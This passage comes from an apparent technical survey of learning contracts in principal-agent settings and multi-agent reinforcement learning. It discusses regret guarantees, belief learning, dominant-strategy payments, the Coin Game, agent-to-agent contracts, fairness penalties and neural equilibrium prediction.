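With this defence, Wu, Zhong and Yang achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The reports help by giving the principal information that outcomes alone would not. But the players repeat a one-step problem, so the agent's actions don't change the situation in the next round. In an MDP, a refusal can also move the task to a state the agent prefers, so the delay would have to outweigh that gain too.

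*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies an MDP in which both the principal and the agent learn. The principal sees the actions and pays for them directly. She first searches for the least payment that induces each action. During this search, she keeps each offer fixed for many episodes because a learning agent needs time to adjust. She then treats the task as her own MDP and applies a standard learning method.

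Helou proves that regret per episode goes to zero, but this regret measures the shortfall in the two players' combined payoff. Payments cancel out of that total, so regret does not rise when an agent tricks the principal into paying 1.3 for an effort that costs him 0.8, as long as he works. The proof also assumes that the agent's own regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, whatever the principal offers. This limits how much he can lose by refusing good offers, and so rules out a long run of false refusals, which a strategic agent might prefer because he would earn the losses back later.

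In Helou's simulation, an agent learns to move along a line, and his fastest action causes pollution that harms the principal. A fixed subsidy for a cleaner detour reduces pollution and raises the combined payoff. Helou set the subsidy in advance, so the simulation does not test the search.

Some assumption of this kind seems necessary. Helou reports that in earlier work on repeated contracts, the principal's regret must grow in proportion to T unless something restricts how the agent responds.

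### An agent with the wrong model of the task

Yılmaz and colleagues also consider a principal who has to learn what the agent believes about the task. She knows the true transition probabilities and his costs, and she sees each action afterwards. She also has a finite list of models that he might believe, and at first considers them equally likely. In each episode, she:

1. draws one model at random, according to her current probabilities;
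2. computes the least-payment contracts by backward recursion, as if the agent believed that model;
3. offers these contracts and records his actions;
4. raises the probability of the models that predicted his actions and lowers that of the others.

The principal learns about the agent's beliefs only from his actions, because the next states follow the true probabilities whatever he believes. In a final state of the running example, suppose the agent believes either that effort gives L with the true probability of 0.9 or that it always gives L. If the principal draws the second model, she offers about 0.89 for L and learns which model he believes from whether he works. If she draws the first, she offers 1 and learns nothing, because he works whichever model he believes.

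Yılmaz and colleagues do not prove a regret bound and leave theoretical guarantees for future work. Their experiments use tasks with five states and three actions, and are run with 200 episodes and 20 trials. Each list contains 300 models. Half are random, and most of the others are similar to the agent's model, the true model or a mixture of the two.

| Steps per episode | Is the agent's model on the list? | Result |
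|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | The principal's beliefs settle on it with all five lists |
| 1 | Yes | In some trials, wrong models keep some probability |
| 3 | No | Her beliefs do not settle on one model, but regret is lower if the list contains models close to his |

With one step per episode, the agent rarely visits some states or takes some actions, so several models can fit his behaviour equally well. A small error in the estimated model sometimes caused a large loss, as expected from the jump in the principal's payoff. But some less accurate models did nearly as well as the true one.

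Their measure of regret counts any difference from the benchmark as a loss, even when the principal does better. They note that this happens. It may be because the principal commits to her contracts at the start of each episode, but the backward recursion does not find her best binding policy. A contract based on a wrong model can then contain a useful threat by accident.

The agent always gives his best response under his own beliefs and never pretends to hold others. A far-sighted agent could gain by acting as if effort hardly improved the outcome, since the principal would then offer more for it. The agent also never learns from experience. If he believed that effort always produces L, he would otherwise probably notice within a few dozen episodes that it sometimes fails. He would then stop working for 0.89, and the principal would have to pay the full 1.

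## Several agents under one principal

When a principal employs several agents, each agent's best action can depend on what the others do. Ivanov and colleagues extend their model to this case by having all the agents act simultaneously in each state. A joint action a, which lists one action for each agent, determines all the rewards and the probability of each possible next state.

The principal sees the joint action, so this version has no hidden effort. She offers each agent i his own contract bᵢ, which lists a payment for every joint action:

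agent i: rᵢ(s, a) + bᵢ(a)

principal: rᵖ(s, a) − Σᵢ bᵢ(a)

These contracts quickly become longer as the number of agents grows. If each agent has four actions, two agents have 16 joint actions and ten have more than a million. In the experiments, the principal therefore recommends an action to each agent and calculates the payments after they have acted.

Once the principal's policy is fixed, the agents play a Markov game, or stochastic game, among themselves. Its solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is based on the current state and his contract, and no agent can gain from any state onward by changing only his own policy.

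The proof that the alternating procedure finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium also holds for several agents if they always coordinate on the equilibrium the principal likes best. This assumption is much stronger than assuming that a single agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, because the equilibria can differ greatly and a tiny extra payment may not move the agents from one to another.

### Two equilibria under the same contracts

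A Prisoner's Dilemma from the same paper shows the problem. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the principal wants both to cooperate. The table gives one agent's payoff, and the other's is symmetric:

| What the two agents do | No payments | 1 to each for mutual cooperation | Also 2 to a lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| He defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 4 | 4 |
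| He cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without payments, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Paying each agent 1 when both cooperate makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, because an agent who expects the other to defect would get 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Separate learning programs may well end up at mutual defection, and Ivanov and colleagues cite experiments on similar games in which they did.

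Their remedy is to make the recommended action dominant, meaning best for each agent whatever the others do. In this game, the principal also promises 2 to an agent who cooperates alone. If both cooperate, she still pays only 2 in total.

With exactly these payments, however, each agent is indifferent between his two actions whatever the other does, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Raising only the payment for lone cooperation would not be enough, because an agent who expects the other to cooperate would still lose nothing by defecting. Paying 1.01 and 2.01 makes cooperation strictly better in both cases and costs the principal 0.02 more.

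### Promises that cost nothing to keep

The idea comes from Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, the journal version of a 2003 paper. They consider an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game but can promise the players non-negative payments that depend on everyone's actions. They assume only that no player chooses an action that another of his actions dominates. If Uᵢ is player i's payoff and z is the joint action the outsider wants, the least she has to pay when the players choose z is:

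k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here z₋ᵢ stands for the other players' parts of z, and x runs over player i's actions. The price is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from z while the others keep to it. Each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma could gain 1, so the price is 2. If z is an equilibrium, nobody can gain and the price is zero.

In their example of a free intervention, two users choose between a fast and a slow server. A user alone on the fast server gets 6, and a user alone on the slow server gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half its value. Both ways of splitting up are equilibria, so the users may fail to coordinate. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now dominant for the first user and the slow one for the second, so they split up and the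 outsider pays nothing.

In a one-shot game with visible actions, the principal therefore pays essentially no more to make each player's action in z dominant than to make z an equilibrium and rely on the players to choose it, because she has to cover the same gains from deviating either way. But the players have to believe her promises of payments that she does not expect to make, and she needs the money to pay if someone makes a mistake.

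### The price when actions are hidden

If the principal sees only the agents' joint result, she cannot promise an agent extra pay for working while the others idle. Making work a dominant strategy for each agent can then be expensive. In a hypothetical example, two agents share a project, and effort costs each of them 0.2. The project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.4 if one works and 0.2 if neither does.

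| What the principal wants | Payments for success | Expected total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by both is an equilibrium | 0.4 to each | 0.72 |
| Effort by both is the only equilibrium | Just over 1 to one agent, just over 0.4 to the other | 1.26 |
| Effort is dominant for both | 1 to each | 1.80 |

When each agent is offered 0.4, it is also an equilibrium for both to idle, because one agent's effort achieves little on its own. The principal can rule this out by making effort a dominant strategy for both, but that costs two and a half times as much. The principal can rule it out more cheaply by paying one agent enough to work regardless, so that the other can count on his effort, though this means paying identical agents differently.

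Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, study how much a principal can lose in this way in one-shot problems where each agent receives a fixed share of the joint reward. They use a broad equilibrium concept, coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action before learning his part. A common signal may coordinate the agents. Common learning methods lead to such distributions when agents play a game repeatedly.

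Their main guarantee covers submodular rewards, where an action adds less the more the agents are already doing. For these rewards, an efficient algorithm finds a contract whose worst coarse correlated equilibrium earns the principal at least a constant fraction of what the best coarse correlated equilibrium under any contract would earn. No such guarantee is possible for XOS rewards, a wider class that includes submodular rewards. The guarantee also does not cover the project above, where one agent's effort makes the other's more valuable.

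### The Coin Game

In a task with many steps, dominance is hard to achieve even when the principal sees every action. What an agent gains by deviating depends on what the others will do in later states, so an exact contract would have to account for their whole policies. Ivanov and colleagues simplify the problem by training the principal as if each agent could only follow every recommendation in an episode or ignore them all and act selfishly. The principal pays each agent the estimated amount he gives up by following the recommendation, given whether the other agent is following his.

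They test this in the Coin Game, a standard task in which selfish learners fail to cooperate. A red and a blue agent move around a 7×7 grid for 50 steps and collect red and blue coins. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other. The agents do best as a pair if each leaves the other's coins alone, but a selfish agent picks up both kinds. The principal wants to maximise welfare, the sum of the agents' own rewards, and values one unit of it as much as ten units of payment. She therefore reduces payments only where this does not hurt cooperation.

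In training, welfare matched that of fully cooperative agents, and payments were just above 30% of welfare. The game was too large to calculate exact best responses, so the test trained new agents from scratch under the finished contracts. Welfare and payments stayed close to their training values, and the new agents followed the recommendations in about 80–90% of states in an average episode.

A simpler scheme with the same budget did much worse. It copied a constant share of each agent's reward to the other, to give each a stake in the other's success. Ivanov and colleagues explain that this scheme pays too much in some states and too little in others, where the agents go back to taking each other's coins.

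Two tests compared what an agent earned using his own learned policy with what he would have earned by following the recommendations. The opponent followed the recommendations in the test for equilibrium and used his own learned policy in the test for dominance. In both tests, the ratio of the two earnings stayed around 1 on average.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison with exact solutions on the game trees. The ratios measure total earnings from the start of the game, whereas a Markov perfect equilibrium requires good choices from every state, including those the agents rarely reach. Dominance requires the recommendations to be best against every possible opponent, but the test used only opponents produced by training. A ratio near 1 shows only that the learning program found no better policy, and a stronger learner might find one.

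A smaller version, with a 3×3 grid and 20 steps, shows why the second test matters. The new agents could not improve on the recommendations when the opponent followed them, but they earned 5–10% more with their own policies when the opponent did not. Welfare was lower than under full cooperation and no higher than under the constant-share scheme. Nudging the agents with extra payments worth 10% of welfare raised it to the cooperative level. The same increase in payments was not enough for the constant-share scheme to reach that level.

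Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the two-strategy simplification caused the failure. Another possible cause is that payments that exactly cover an agent's loss leave him indifferent, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The extra payments would help with both problems.

### Contracts the agents make among themselves

The constant-share scheme is based on *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), whose model has no outside principal. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a binding contract that transfers rewards between the agents, depending on states and actions. The transfers always add up to zero, and any agent can veto the contract.

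In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The proposed contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5, so both get −1.5 when only one defects. This makes cooperation strictly dominant without any outside money. Both agents prefer the −1 they get under the contract to the −2 they would get without it.

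These contracts can require an agent to pay, whereas limited liability prevents the principal from charging an agent. For example, in the game Cleanup, apples are the only source of reward and grow only if the river is clean enough, so one agent can pay another for each polluted square of river the other cleans.

Christoffersen and colleagues state a general theorem for Markov games in which everyone sees the state. If the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises the agents' total reward. Large enough fines can deter any deviation from the best joint plan, and the agent who proposes the contract wants that plan because he can claim the entire gain from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he can ask the other agent to pay him 1 for signing. He ends up with 0 and the other agent with −2, which is what the other agent would get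 without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this division may be unfair.

As the game is defined, however, the theorem needs a further assumption about voting. The agents vote at the same time, and a contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma always vote no, neither can change the result by voting yes, so rejecting every contract and then defecting is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The agents therefore face an equilibrium-selection problem of their own, even though each contract can make the right actions dominant. Requiring each agent to vote as if his vote were decisive would rule out this equilibrium.

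Christoffersen and colleagues also test contracts in larger games, with two, four and eight agents. They report that in Cleanup and in Harvest, where agents are tempted to eat apples faster than they regrow, their training method came close to or beat a central controller trained for the same number of steps. The controller had not yet found the best joint plan in the cases where it lost, since no method can beat that plan.

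### Agents of different hidden types

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* aims for an even distribution of wealth rather than an equilibrium. Each agent has a hidden type, a number that scales the rewards he produces. The principal cannot tailor her offers to the types, so in each state she offers every agent the same share of the rewards he collects, and each agent can refuse. She maximizes her own profit minus a penalty proportional to the variance of wealth among all parties, including herself.

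The experiments use two agents and two games, a modified Coin Game and Gather-Trade-Build. In Gather-Trade-Build, agents collect materials, trade them and build houses. The table gives averages over five runs. The equality index is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so an index of 1 means everyone has the same wealth.

| Game | Principal's policy | Total wealth | Wealth of the poorest party | Equality index |
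|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | Maximises her own profit | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| Coin Game | Always pays two-thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 0.95 |
| Coin Game | Variance penalty | 45.5 | 14.7 | 0.99 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | Maximises her own profit | 134.5 | 17.7 | 0.85 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | Always pays two-thirds | 180.7 | 38.3 | 0.92 |
| Gather-Trade-Build | Variance penalty | 306.4 | 75.5 | 0.91 |

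In the Coin Game, the penalty made the distribution more equal without reducing total wealth. In Gather-Trade-Build, it made everyone richer, but the distribution was no more equal than under a fixed share. That result varied a lot between runs and depended on the size of the penalty. When the penalty was ten times as large, total wealth (152.3) and the poorest party's wealth (33.1) were both below the fixed-share figures.

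The purely selfish principal's result in the Coin Game looks like a failure of learning, since the wealth figures imply that she kept less than 4, while a fixed share of two-thirds would have left her more than 15. The paper suggests that agents have little reason to explore and improve when offers barely cover their costs. A concern for fairness may therefore have helped partly by keeping her offers high enough for the agents to learn.

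### Choosing one equilibrium by rule

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) handles multiple equilibria by selecting one with a fixed rule. It uses both coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria, in which a signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. Among the distributions in which no agent can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, the rule selects the one with maximum entropy (the most random), which is never the principal's most optimistic case.

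This rule also smooths out the jump in the principal's payoff. In a final state of the running example, a payment of exactly 1 for L leaves the agent indifferent, so under the rule he works half the time. As the payment rises, he loses more by idling and does it less often. The principal's best offer is then about 1.08. The agent works 84% of the time, and she expects to keep 0.37 instead of 0.5. With the same offer, she would keep 0.43 if the agent responded exactly. She gives up some profit, but her payoff now changes gradually with the contract, so a learning method can improve the contract step by step.

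Thoma and colleagues use two neural networks. The first, trained in advance, predicts the selected equilibrium of any game up to a certain size. The second takes a contract problem as input and outputs payments. It is trained by using the first network to calculate how each payment affects the principal's payoff. The contract problems have two agents with hidden actions, 2 to 16 actions per agent, and 2 to 10 outcomes.

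The table gives the principal's average gain over offering no contract. The percentages show how often the proposed contract left her at least as well off.

| Type of equilibrium | Gain according to the equilibrium network | Gain according to an exact solver | Exact gain after a local search for better payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) | 0.29 (93%) |
| Coarse correlated | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) | 0.52 (97%) |

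For correlated equilibria, most of the predicted gain disappeared when a solver calculated the equilibrium accurately, and almost half of the contracts made the principal worse off. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the contract network had learned to exploit errors in the equilibrium network. They propose retraining the equilibrium network on the games that the contracts create.

The method handles one-shot games. In a task with several steps, an error in predicting the equilibrium at a later step would also distort the contracts for earlier steps.
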